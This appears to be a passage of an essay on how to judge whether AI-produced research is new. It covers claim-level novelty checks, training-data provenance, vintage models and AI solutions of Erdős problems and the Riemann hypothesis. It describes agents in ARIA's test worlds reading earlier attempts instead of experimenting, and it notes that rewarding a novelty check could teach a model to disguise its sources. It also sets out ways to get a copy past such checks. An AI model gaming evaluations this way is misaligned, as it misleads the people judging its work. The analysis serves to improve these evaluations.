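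Liu and colleagues gave the first version of The AI Scientist a newer model and replaced its keyword search with an embedding search over a small pool. The system had passed everything in Beel and colleagues' test, but with these changes it caught every disguised idea and rejected half of the ideas that later papers supported. Because both changes were made together, it isn't possible to say which mattered more, but the same design can be far too lenient or far too strict depending on its components.

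CoI-Agent was the only older check to do well on both counts. Many of the test items share a source paper, and after Liu and colleagues adjusted for this, its results on whole proposals were not significantly different from ClaimNov's. ClaimNov had a clearer advantage on the hybrids, where it kept 91 and CoI-Agent kept 76. A simple baseline that also worked claim by claim kept 83, and its gap from ClaimNov could be due to chance, but it rejected 11.5% of the later-realized ideas.

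When Liu and colleagues gave ClaimNov's judge the nearest abstracts instead of the matched claims, false alarms rose from 1.5% to 11.8%. When they rejected every proposal with a central claim that an earlier paper had established, false alarms reached 56.8%. So checking claims individually helps only if an old claim doesn't automatically disqualify the proposal.

ClaimNov was less good at finding the source of an old claim. In the disputed set, its top-ranked paper matched the one the reviewer had named in only 21% of cases, compared with 37% for choosing the paper nearest to the whole proposal. Both figures are noisy, because annotators who read 100 such disputes thought only 59 were genuine.

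### What the 97% depends on

ClaimNov caught 367 of 380 whole papers in disguise (97%), but it did much worse on old ideas that models had arrived at without anyone disguising them. From the 3,000 generated ideas, a model had picked out several hundred that some earlier paper already seemed to contain. Liu and colleagues tested 407 of these. ClaimNov rejected 18% of them, while the same judge rejected 55% when given abstracts.

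Those labels are noisy, so annotators read a sample of 15 ideas and agreed that 9 were already done. A version of ClaimNov rejected 1 of the 9. The judge reading abstracts rejected 7 of the 9, but also 3 of the 6 that were new. The annotators also read 45 of the later-realized ideas and confirmed only 28 as new. ClaimNov rejected 2 of those 28 and none of the 17 that the annotators considered old.

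These samples are small, with one annotator per idea, but their results agree. ClaimNov's false-alarm rate is low partly because it rarely rejects anything short of a near-copy. It would probably catch many of the paraphrases that Gupta and Pruthi's experts found and pass most of the partial overlaps. This is reasonable for a developer who loses more by discarding a new idea than by running a wasted experiment, but it would work poorly for a journal.

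The models in the experiment were also closely related. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the ideas, disguised the papers, verified the hardest disguises and gave the verdicts, and Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company, labelled the later-realized ideas. A model may see through its own disguises more easily than another model's. Liu and colleagues tested two judges from other companies on 347 of the disguises. These judges caught 287 and 304, compared with 334 for Sonnet. Both were weaker models, so Sonnet's higher count could come from its greater ability or from having written the disguises. The labels were better supported, since ClaimNov's false-alarm rate was 1.3% on the ideas that GPT-5 confirmed as new.

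The bigger difference between the experiment and real use is the search. Liu and colleagues put each source paper in a pool with at most 19 others, so the check had to recognise the source but barely had to search for it. When they enlarged the pools to about 200 papers for 40 of the sources, the number of copies caught at the hardest level of disguise fell from 35 to 28. CoI-Agent caught 35 in the larger pools, but it also rejected 8 proposals when the source was removed, while ClaimNov rejected 1. A real search has to cover millions of papers. If it found the source half the time, a judge that recognised 97% of the sources it was shown would catch about 48% of copies.

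All the proposals came from English-language AI research. ClaimNov's weights reflect a guess about which contributions matter most in that field, and Liu and colleagues expect other fields to need different weights.

### Getting a copy past the check

The easiest way to game a check of the record is to disguise the source. Liu and colleagues produced their hardest disguises with a single prompt, and an owner could do the same for a few cents. In the larger pools, 12 of 40 got through. An owner who can see the check's reasons for a rejection also learns which source and claims matched. In a small pilot, Liu and colleagues sent this information back to the system that generated the ideas so that it could try again, but a dishonest user could use it to change only the wording. Liu and colleagues also suggest using the check as a reward when training research agents. This could teach a model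 to disguise its sources, since a rewording that lowers the coverage ratings would earn the same reward as a new idea.

An owner can also split up the claims. ClaimNov's judge looks for one paper that contains the core of the proposal, so an owner can take the problem from one paper and the method from another. A patent examiner would then consider whether the combination was obvious, but ClaimNov has no equivalent test. An owner can also break a borrowed contribution into narrow pieces, or mention it so briefly that the first step doesn't extract it. The first step misses contributions even when nobody is trying to hide them. In the disputed set, it extracted a claim of the right type in only 12 of the 39 cases where the dispute was about a dataset or other resource. If the novelty score were used without the judge, an owner could raise it by adding trivial claims that nobody had bothered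 to make.

An owner can also copy from places a novelty check doesn't search. US patent law would count the swarming thesis as prior art in any country or language if the public could consult it, but automated checks cover less. The second version of The AI Scientist retrieves ten results sorted by citations, so an uncited paper is fairly safe to copy. ClaimNov uses abstracts, so it would miss a result that appears only in a paper's appendix. Neither would catch a result translated from a thesis in another language. Journals and funders can make such copying harder by choosing which collection to search, instead of accepting the owner's search, and by asking a specialist who reads the languages the earlier work is likely to be in.

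## Whether the result was in the model's training data

A system that translates an obscure thesis has recalled old work, even if no search ever finds the thesis. A system that reaches the same result from sensor recordings, without ever having had access to the thesis, has rediscovered it. A journal could reject both papers because the result was already known. Rediscovery is only psychologically novel, but it is harder than recall and, like the isolated mathematician's proof of Euclid's theorem, is better evidence of ability.

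Being in the published record and being in the training data can come apart in both directions:

| | A search of the record finds it | No search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| **In the training data** | The system suggests survival analysis for data on relapses, as many textbooks do | The system repeats a beekeeper's remark about warm nights from a web forum that has since closed |
| **Not in the training data** | The system reaches a result that a journal published a month after the training cutoff | The system finds a pattern in this year's hive recordings that nobody has described |

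A system can't have recalled a result that was absent from its training data, its prompt and everything it retrieved. If the result was present, the system may still have worked it out, as a student who once read a proof may later derive it from scratch. So finding the result in the training data doesn't prove recall, although it removes the best evidence for rediscovery.

### Matching the wording

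Anyone can search a model's training text if the developer has published it, as the Allen Institute for AI has for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches trillions of training tokens (words or pieces of words) for the longest stretches of a model's output that occur there word for word, then ranks the documents that contain them. The tool uses a sorted index of positions in the text. Each step of a search can halve the positions that remain, so searching four trillion positions would take about 42 steps.

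A related measure, n-gram novelty, is the share of an output's n-word sequences that never occur in the training text. "Colonies swarm earlier in hives that stay warm at night" has ten words and so six five-word sequences. If a beekeeping manual in the training text contains "hives that stay warm at night", and the other four sequences occur nowhere in that text, the novelty is 4/6, or 67%. The score depends heavily on n, because almost every individual word occurs in the training text and almost every twenty-word sequence is new.

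A long verbatim match is strong evidence that the model learned the wording from its training text, unless it is a stock phrase. A missing match is weak evidence of novelty, because rewording can hide a source from this method as easily as from a novelty check that compares keywords. *OLMoTrace* has this weakness with computer code too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source well below where a rival method did, because each renamed variable broke the match and left fragments that many other programs shared. *OLMoTrace* did better than the rival method on seven-token passages, which rarely contained a renamed variable.

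Developers can make this problem worse by training on paraphrases. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans describes how laboratories already use one model to reword documents to train another. A developer who released the original documents but withheld the paraphrases could hide the source of much of the model's wording. Most leading developers don't release their training data at all, so outsiders can't check a claim that a result wasn't in it. Letting an outside auditor search the data confidentially would help if the auditor got all of it, including data from later rounds of training.

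### Estimating influence

Influence estimates are meant to identify the training documents without which the model would have been less likely to produce a given output. The direct method is to train the model again without one document and compare the results. Evans says that training a state-of-the-art model might cost upwards of $200 million, so nobody is going to test the swarming thesis this way. Researchers can use an approximation instead:

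influence of document *d* on output *y* ≈ ∇L(*y*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*d*)

Here L is the loss, which is higher the less probable a text is under the model. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss changes with each of the model's internal numbers. The matrix H describes how the loss on the whole training set curves as those numbers change, and its inverse gives less weight to changes that would sharply raise that loss. The influence is large and positive if learning *d* also makes *y* more likely.

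Computing H exactly is impractical for a model with billions of internal numbers, so estimates use further approximations. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't identify who had the idea. The most influential document for the beehive paper might be a statistics textbook, because the paper uses so much of its vocabulary. If 400 documents contained the same idea, removing any one of them might barely affect the output, so each would have little influence even though the model learned the idea from them. A developer could cause this deliberately by adding hundreds of reworded copies of a source to the training data. Estimating the influence of the whole group would solve the problem, but only if the evaluator recognised that the copies belonged together.

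### Testing for memorisation

Memorisation tests don't require access to the training data. An examiner can give the model the first half of an abstract and see whether it supplies the rest, or check whether the model assigns a much higher probability to a paper than to similar papers published after its training cutoff. If the model has no search tool and completes a long, distinctive passage word for word, the passage was almost certainly in its training data.

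An examiner learns much less when a model fails to recite a result than when it succeeds. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model, TypewriterLM, on text from 1700 to 1913 and asked it about major historical events. The better version described the event correctly and gave the right year for only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, although its 54 billion tokens of training text presumably covered many more. Larger models remember more, but their developers can train them to refuse to recite or can filter long quotations out of their answers. Either measure would hide the memorisation, but the model could still use the ideas it had memorised.

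Another kind of test removes cues that might prompt a memory and checks whether performance drops. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes giving a model pairs of rival scientific explanations and asking which one was a reinterpretation. One pair set Einstein's account of relativistic mass against Hendrik Lorentz's, which was based on the aether, the medium once thought to carry light. The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials when the original names were kept, but in only 48% when every identifier was replaced (guessing would give 50%). It still got the relativity pair right every time after the replacement, because it could recognise the formula (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) even with different letters.

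Two of the five episodes were constructed for the experiment, and renaming lowered accuracy on those from 83% to 25%. The model presumably couldn't have remembered them, so the names must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the problem easier to understand. A drop after renaming therefore overstates how much the model relied on memory, and the relativity result shows that renaming can also fail to remove that reliance.

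Telling a current model to behave as if its training had stopped earlier takes even less work. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question. For example, a model might avoid mentioning Einstein and still favour the line of reasoning that led to relativity.

### Questions settled after the cutoff

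If researchers first answered a question after the model's training cutoff, the model can't have learned their answer in training. In a February roundup, Anthropic (2026) described mathematicians building a "genuinely held-out" test for frontier models, meaning one whose questions and answers are kept out of training. Such questions separate recall from discovery more cleanly than a memorisation test, and they work on the strongest models available.

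The date on a paper can be misleading, because its main idea may have appeared in a talk, a grant application or a forum post two years earlier. Luo and colleagues also note that a model's reported cutoff can differ from its effective one. A developer could exaggerate a model's results by continuing to train it on recent papers while still advertising the old cutoff, or by trying hundreds of recent questions and publicising the three it got right. Examiners can prevent the second trick by choosing the questions themselves and reporting every attempt. They also need new questions regularly, because published answers will end up in the next model's training data.

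### Models trained only on the past

Developers can also set the training cutoff far in the past. One proposal is to test whether an AI trained only on data up to 1905 could discover special relativity. Evans uses the term "vintage model" for a model trained only on text up to a chosen date, and suggests testing whether such a model can reinvent later ideas. Examiners could test a model with a 1989 cutoff on inventing the web or quantum computing, and one with a 1600 cutoff on discovering Newton's laws. They already know that these ideas were good, whereas a new theory might take decades to assess.

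The best-known version comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, his test for human-level AI was whether a system could have come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from the information Einstein had. By February 2026 he had added that the model would learn only what people knew by 1911, four years before Einstein completed the theory. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that several teams have since begun building such models.

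Luo and colleagues compared five vintage models by asking each about events before and after its cutoff. The last two columns show how often a model added correct information beyond the question, whether or not it gave the right year. For models with several versions, the figures are for the version that leaked most.

| Model | Cutoff | Size (billions of internal numbers) | Earlier events known | Later events known |
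|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

Other models trained only on older text include Ranke-4B, a family built by economic historians with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model whose training data stops at 1840.

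None of these models is reported to have made a major discovery. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and relativity. Hla described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. According to 张, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, and tended to imitate the language of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena.

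In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write Python, a modern programming language. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each new problem. All the correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, the model saw a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but the model could also have found a one-character edit by luck in 100 attempts.

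These failures don't show that language models are incapable of such discoveries. Today's vintage models are too weak to test the claim in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) that language models lack a mechanism for abduction, the invention of a new explanation. Zahavy argues that abduction matters most when data are scarce, as they were for general relativity. But a model that has learned only a fifth of the major events before 1913 probably hasn't learned the physics well either. The training data also lacks much of what Einstein read. Einstein and many of the physicists around him published in German, and TypewriterLM's training text is entirely in English. About 98% of that text is from a collection of Harvard Library books, and only 0.13% is from Royal Society papers.

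### Leakage from the future

Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is difficult. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the library catalogue sometimes dated a journal by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass as text from before 1913. Old books can also have modern introductions and footnotes. *Introducing talkie* reports that the 13-billion-parameter version of talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, despite a filter for anachronisms. Levine and colleagues call vintage models contamination-free "by construction", but these examples show that later information can still get in.

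Modern AI can also introduce later knowledge. AI systems that transcribe scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts, so talkie's developers used older software, even though it makes more spelling errors. They then used two Claude models to help teach talkie to hold a conversation, and concede that such training inevitably makes it somewhat anachronistic. Luo and colleagues were stricter. Claude wrote some of their training questions, but they accepted an answer only if its words, apart from a short list of words like "the", came from a pre-1913 source passage.

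Evans also points out that what people preserve depends on what later turns out to matter. If libraries took more care to keep and digitise Lorentz's papers because Einstein made them famous, even a collection of genuine 1904 documents contains a hint about where to look.

Checking for leaks is difficult too. One method measures how improbable descriptions of each year's events are under the model and looks for a rise after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues found such a rise in vintage models and none in a modern one. But in the *Lüshi-1840* experiments, other models of older Chinese text showed a rise at 1840 whether or not their training text stopped there. One of them had trained on a collection that included the history used in the test.

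Asking about events directly is better, but it will miss most leaks. Talkie gave some correct information about 0.9% of later events and 53.3% of earlier ones. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate as earlier ones, its training text would cover about 0.9/53.3, or 1.7%, of the later events. The true share could be higher, because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents and are harder to recall. It could be lower if Talkie guessed some correct answers from the wording of the questions.

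A developer who wanted to pass Hassabis's test could add a 1920 relativity textbook to the training text, falsely dated 1902. A book of 100,000 tokens would be about 0.0002% of TypewriterLM's training text, and questions about wars and presidents wouldn't reveal it. The developer might need to include several copies for the model to learn much. Examiners should therefore search the training text for the discovery itself, including its equations and early names, before they question the model.

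### Hints from the examiner

Hla also gave Machina Mirabilis the lift thought experiment, in which someone inside a closed lift can't tell acceleration from gravity. This was one of the main ideas that led Einstein to general relativity.

Even a yes-or-no hint from someone who knows the answer can halve the number of possibilities, so ten such hints could reduce the fifty million pairs of ideas in the earlier example to about 49,000. Examiners could measure the effect of hints by starting with a neutral question and adding them one at a time, in an order fixed in advance. A model that needed only the experimental anomalies as hints would have done far more than one that needed the lift.

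Examiners can also give a model too much credit when reading its answers. A sentence about pulses of light looks impressive to someone who knows about photons, but the model may have stated many wrong ideas just as confidently. A developer who could choose the hints, the number of attempts and the answer to publish could produce an apparent success without any leaked data. One safeguard would be to ask the model to commit to a single theory and derive a prediction from it, then have physicists grade the derivation without knowing which model or prompt produced it.

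### Invented worlds and retrieved answers

Examiners can avoid historical leakage by inventing the laws that a model must discover. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model data from simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. According to 张, the model came up with a different law of gravity for each system, all of them wrong. Because Newton's laws are famous, a stricter test would use laws that no physicist has proposed.

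The British government research agency ARIA (2026) built simulated worlds with hidden rules for AI agents to find by experiment. In early runs, agents that could see old logs or shared folders sometimes looked through previous attempts instead of running the experiments. Although the rules weren't in the training data, these agents could still have taken them from earlier attempts.

Even if a paper appeared after the model's cutoff, a system with web access can download it during the run, or a developer can put its main idea in the prompt. Examiners can keep the system from finding such papers online by running it offline or giving it a search index that stops at the cutoff. They also need a complete log of what the system read, including the prompts and any files left over from earlier runs.

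## What the first solution of an open problem shows

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in the published record or in any model's training data. A system that solves it has therefore found something historically new, and examiners don't have to search for a source it may have reworded. This reasoning holds only if the problem is open, which can be hard to establish. The solution also shows only that the result is new, since the system may have used a decades-old method to reach it.

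### Ten problems that only looked open

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president of the AI company OpenAI, announced that its GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published solutions that he hadn't known about, and that Weil deleted the post. Weil had been passing on a more careful post by Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, who had described the ten problems only as "listed as open".

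On Bloom's site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. This is a novelty check, and it can fail for the same reasons as any other. Some solutions are very hard to find. Scientific American reports, for example, that a remark published in 1981 had already settled problem 1089. GPT-5 was useful for finding such papers, but the results belonged to the people who had published them.

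### Erdős problems that AI solved first

An AI system solved Erdős problem 728, which was apparently open. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, it did so more or less without human help, after some feedback on a first attempt. Nobody could find the result in the literature, but people did find similar results with similar proofs. So as far as anyone knows, the AI proved a new result using a mostly known method.

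Tao keeps a public page that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems. According to Scientific American, the page listed about 100 problems that AI had helped move to the "solved" column in the months after October 2025. Most of that help was literature search. In many other cases, models and the mathematicians prompting them combined existing theorems. In at least two cases, a model produced an original proof with little human input.

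When the research organisation Epoch AI reported on Bloom's site, the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 565 were solved and 652 unsolved. An earlier count had 483 solved out of 1,179, so the number solved had risen by 82. The number unsolved has fallen since, because OpenAI released more than 700 proofs at once in October 2026. These included solutions to many of the 68 problems that Bloom selected from the site for Epoch AI's benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős*.

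The best-known Erdős problem that AI has solved is the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, given the number of points. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". Gowers nevertheless thought that no human should get credit for the solution. That seems right, since human mathematicians also build on theorems that other people proved, and we don't usually credit those people with the new solutions.

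### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs at which the function equals zero. In 1859 Riemann conjectured that all of them, apart from some that are easy to locate, lie on a single line. If he was right, the number of primes up to X never differs from a certain smooth estimate by much more than √X.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. It also covers the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof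 of the Riemann Hypothesis*. So the result is new and correct, and the remaining question is how new the ideas are.

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov. In 1969 Stepanov gave a simpler proof of an already proven analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. His method is to build a function with a zero of high multiplicity at every point of the curve, as (x − 2)³ has a zero of multiplicity three at x = 2. The function's degree limits how many zeros it can have, counted with multiplicity, so the curve can't have too many points.

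Multiplicity is hard to find in the whole numbers, and looking for it is a bit like trying to differentiate them. The new proof gets a similar effect from a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X.

A simplified calculation shows why that length works. Let R be the error in the estimate of the primes and m the number of lifts. The gain from the chain grows in proportion to m, but part of the loss grows as m². Suppose the rest of the loss is about X. Then mR ≤ X + m², so R ≤ X/m + m. If X is a million, the bound is 100,010 for a chain of either 10 or 100,000 lifts, but 2,000 for a chain of 1,000. For any X, the bound is smallest at m = √X, where it equals 2√X, and the hypothesis predicts an error of about √X.

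In the announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge also reports starting from a simplified setting in which one of the two ideas was already new. Alpöge admits to having little mastery of the more advanced symmetric functions that the proof needed, so Claude supplied much of that part. The timeline starts with a result that OpenAI published on 6 October, a determinant based on Stepanov's method, and ends with the finished proof on 16 November. Part of the idea may therefore have come from another company's AI.

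According to Quanta Magazine, this proof, unlike other recent AI results, needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. That fits Alpöge's account, but his account is almost the only evidence. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge says some of its descriptions paraphrase Claude's summary and might make no sense.

In March, Tao had said that mathematicians prized the hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Williams (2026) quotes him in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* and says that the proof is still too long, broad and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains new ideas of wider use. A proof alone doesn't show that Tao's expectation was right, because known methods might have been enough.

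Other mathematicians' first reactions don't settle whether the proof is new or a recombination of known ideas. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results from most to least "digested" and put the Riemann proof last. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, looked at an AI-generated breakdown of the proof and wrote that it contained basically all the number theory of the last 50 years. His comment suggests that the proof combines a great deal of known theory, but doesn't show whether it does so in a new way. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof might be mathematics' equivalent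 of AlphaGo's move 37. If so, it could be astonishing and still be exploratory in Boden's sense, as that move was.

Shortening the proof should help identify the new idea, because whatever remains after every simplification is a good candidate. Five days after the first release, a team at Anthropic cut the proof from 17 million lines to 76,000. By 2 December, Holtz (2026) had written a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that draws on the Lean proof and two later accounts of it but leaves one essential bound unproved. If the √X chain is still in the proof that textbooks eventually print, historians will have a much better case for calling the chain a new method.

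The method of a solution can matter more than the result, as in Claude's earlier work on the zeta function. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* proves that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple (have multiplicity one) and lie on Riemann's line. The mathematician Hugh Montgomery had reached the same fraction for simple zeros by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Claude used exactly the same information about the primes but did not need the assumption, which is probably the new idea that Maynard had in mind. Anthropic had its own mathematicians compare the paper with earlier work. Three months later the hypothesis itself had been proved, so the two-thirds result now follows from Montgomery's, and any lasting value the paper has is in its method.

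### New results by known methods

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Its rank is the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate all its solutions in whole numbers and fractions, apart from a finite number of extras. The curve y² = x³ − 2 has rank 1 because a standard procedure generates every such solution from x = 3, y = 5. Curves of high rank are very hard to find. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026).

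The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The curves are new results, and anyone with the right software can check that their starting solutions are independent. But mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding one more curve by the same technique is unlikely to settle the question.

Factoring records are similar. The security of RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on how hard it is to find the two primes whose product is a given large number. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits long. That September, the record was broken twice in 16 days. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896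 bits with Claude.

The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, then ran it on idle machines. No one had published the prime factors of RSA-896 before, and anyone can confirm them with one multiplication. But the agents found them by running a known kind of calculation more efficiently. That is good engineering and may include some new programming, but it didn't require a new theory of factoring.

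The attack on HAWK is harder to classify. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

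Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits. Breaking a scheme with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and halving its strength to 64 bits cuts that to about 2⁶⁴. Faster computers reduce the time each step takes, but this attack reduced the number of steps, so it needed an insight about HAWK that the reviewers had missed. That makes the attack more like the two-thirds theorem than like RSA-896.

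The attack might still be a known kind applied to a new scheme. A cryptographer could check by listing its steps and looking for each one in earlier attacks on related schemes. If the attack led to new ways of breaking other schemes, that would also suggest it was novel. My guess is that it is a new application of a known kind of attack with at least one new step, but that guess shouldn't be recorded as a verdict.

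### New proofs of old theorems

AI systems have also produced very large proofs of theorems that people had already proved. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and in September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of it. The proof has about 13 million lines and more than 29,000 theorems. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that agents directed by its staff took 24 days.

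Mathematicians had already accepted both theorems, so neither project has result novelty as the Riemann proof does. A headline saying that AI "proved Fermat's Last Theorem" would be true but misleading. The formal texts are new, however, and make the theorems more certain. They can also contain small discoveries. The work on finite simple groups exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments, and an argument that repairs such an error may be new even though the theorem isn't.

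These projects also show that a proof's length is a poor guide to its novelty. The formal proof of Fermat's theorem is about 170 times as long as the shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### What long failure shows

When experts have failed to solve a problem for decades, its solution probably wasn't obvious to them. Patent lawyers use a similar argument, which they call long-felt need. The argument is stronger when more people have seriously tried to solve the problem, but the problem's age can be a bad guide to how many did.

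Suppose a specialist who made a serious attempt at a problem would find an obvious solution half the time. If the solution were obvious, ten independent attempts would all fail with a probability of only 1 in 1,024, so ten failures would be strong evidence that it isn't obvious. A single attempt would fail half the time, so one failure would be very weak evidence. If nobody had tried to solve the problem, its age would not be evidence that the solution isn't obvious, even if the problem were ninety years old.

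The Decoder reports Tao's warning that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that many of the easier ones have never been seriously studied. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes Bloom's hope that modern techniques would solve the obscure problems and leave a core of hard ones. An AI solution to one of the obscure problems may be the first because no one had seriously tried the problem before.

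The Riemann hypothesis is at the other extreme, since generations of leading mathematicians worked on it. Forecasts are separate evidence of its difficulty, because people made them before hindsight could make the solution look easy. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include this one, by the end of 2026. These were partly forecasts about AI, but few people would have made them if they had thought a proof would be easy to find.

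A long history of failure doesn't show which part of a solution was hard. If OpenAI's determinant was the essential step towards the Riemann proof, the 167 years of failure are mostly evidence that the determinant wasn't obvious, since the rest of the proof took about six weeks.

Experts can also fail for reasons that have little to do with missing ideas. Six years passed between factoring records partly because an attempt needs a lot of computing, and few people had reason to pay for it. A proof may need more branches of mathematics than any one person knows, or more patience than anyone has. In such cases a system can succeed through breadth of knowledge or sustained effort. It has still done something that experts couldn't do, but their failure is weaker evidence that the solution contains a new idea. The failures may not be independent either. If every specialist learned the same approach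 from the same textbooks, a hundred failures may show only that this one approach doesn't work.

HAWK is an intermediate case. Two years is a short time, but the reviewers were looking for this kind of weakness and had good reason to report it. Their failure to find it is probably stronger evidence than fifty years without a reported solution to a problem that nobody was reading.

### Choosing problems, successes and credits

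The first solution of an open problem doesn't necessarily show that a system can solve anything experts had found difficult, because the problem may have been neglected. If a system tries 600 neglected problems and solves 2%, its owner can announce 12 genuine first solutions. The owner can also have the system invent new questions, which nobody else has had a chance to answer. Ambiguous wording can also make a first solution easier to get. Erdős stated some problems unclearly, and a solution to a carelessly worded version of a problem may miss what made it interesting.

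Reporting only successes makes this worse. Bloom told Physics World that AI seems to do much better at some types of mathematics than others, so a list of solved problems will overrepresent the types it does well. Knowing about the 588 failures greatly changes how a reader interprets the 12 successes. OpenAI's October release contained 706 results, but that number alone doesn't show what share of the attempted problems they represent.

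As with questions settled after a training cutoff, the best protection is for someone else to choose the problems. Bloom's benchmark provides this protection with 68 problems, each of which a system has to settle with a complete Lean proof or disproof. The Riemann hypothesis had the same protection informally, because people had named it as a test long before any AI could attempt it. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that one could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

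Rewarding whoever comes first also encourages people to publish before they understand what they have. OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, on 8 September 2026. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem, building on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). De Toffoli and Duede say in *After Math* (2026) that the announcement set off a debate about credit and about what the humans and machines had each contributed. The order of two announcements made hours apart does not show whose method was newer.

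Tao has argued for giving less weight to being first and more to explaining results and finding the right proofs. Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026) describes a common view among mathematicians that solving problems was always a proxy for advancing human understanding. The proxy loses value when a machine can produce proofs that nobody understands. Sanderson would give academic credit for new and compelling explanations of why a proof works. This would help in judging whether a method is new, because someone who can explain a proof can usually say which step is new.

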